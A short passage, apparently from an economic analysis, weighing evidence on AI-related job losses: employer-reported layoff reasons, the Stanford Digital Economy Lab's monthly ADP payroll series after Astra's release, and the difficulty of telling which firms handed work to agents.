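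The November jump in layoffs that employers blamed on AI is more recent evidence, but it relies on the reasons employers gave. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its version of the ADP series every month and should provide the first useful payroll figures for the period after Astra's release. Those figures will show general trends in exposed occupations, but researchers would still need to know which firms had given the work to agents.
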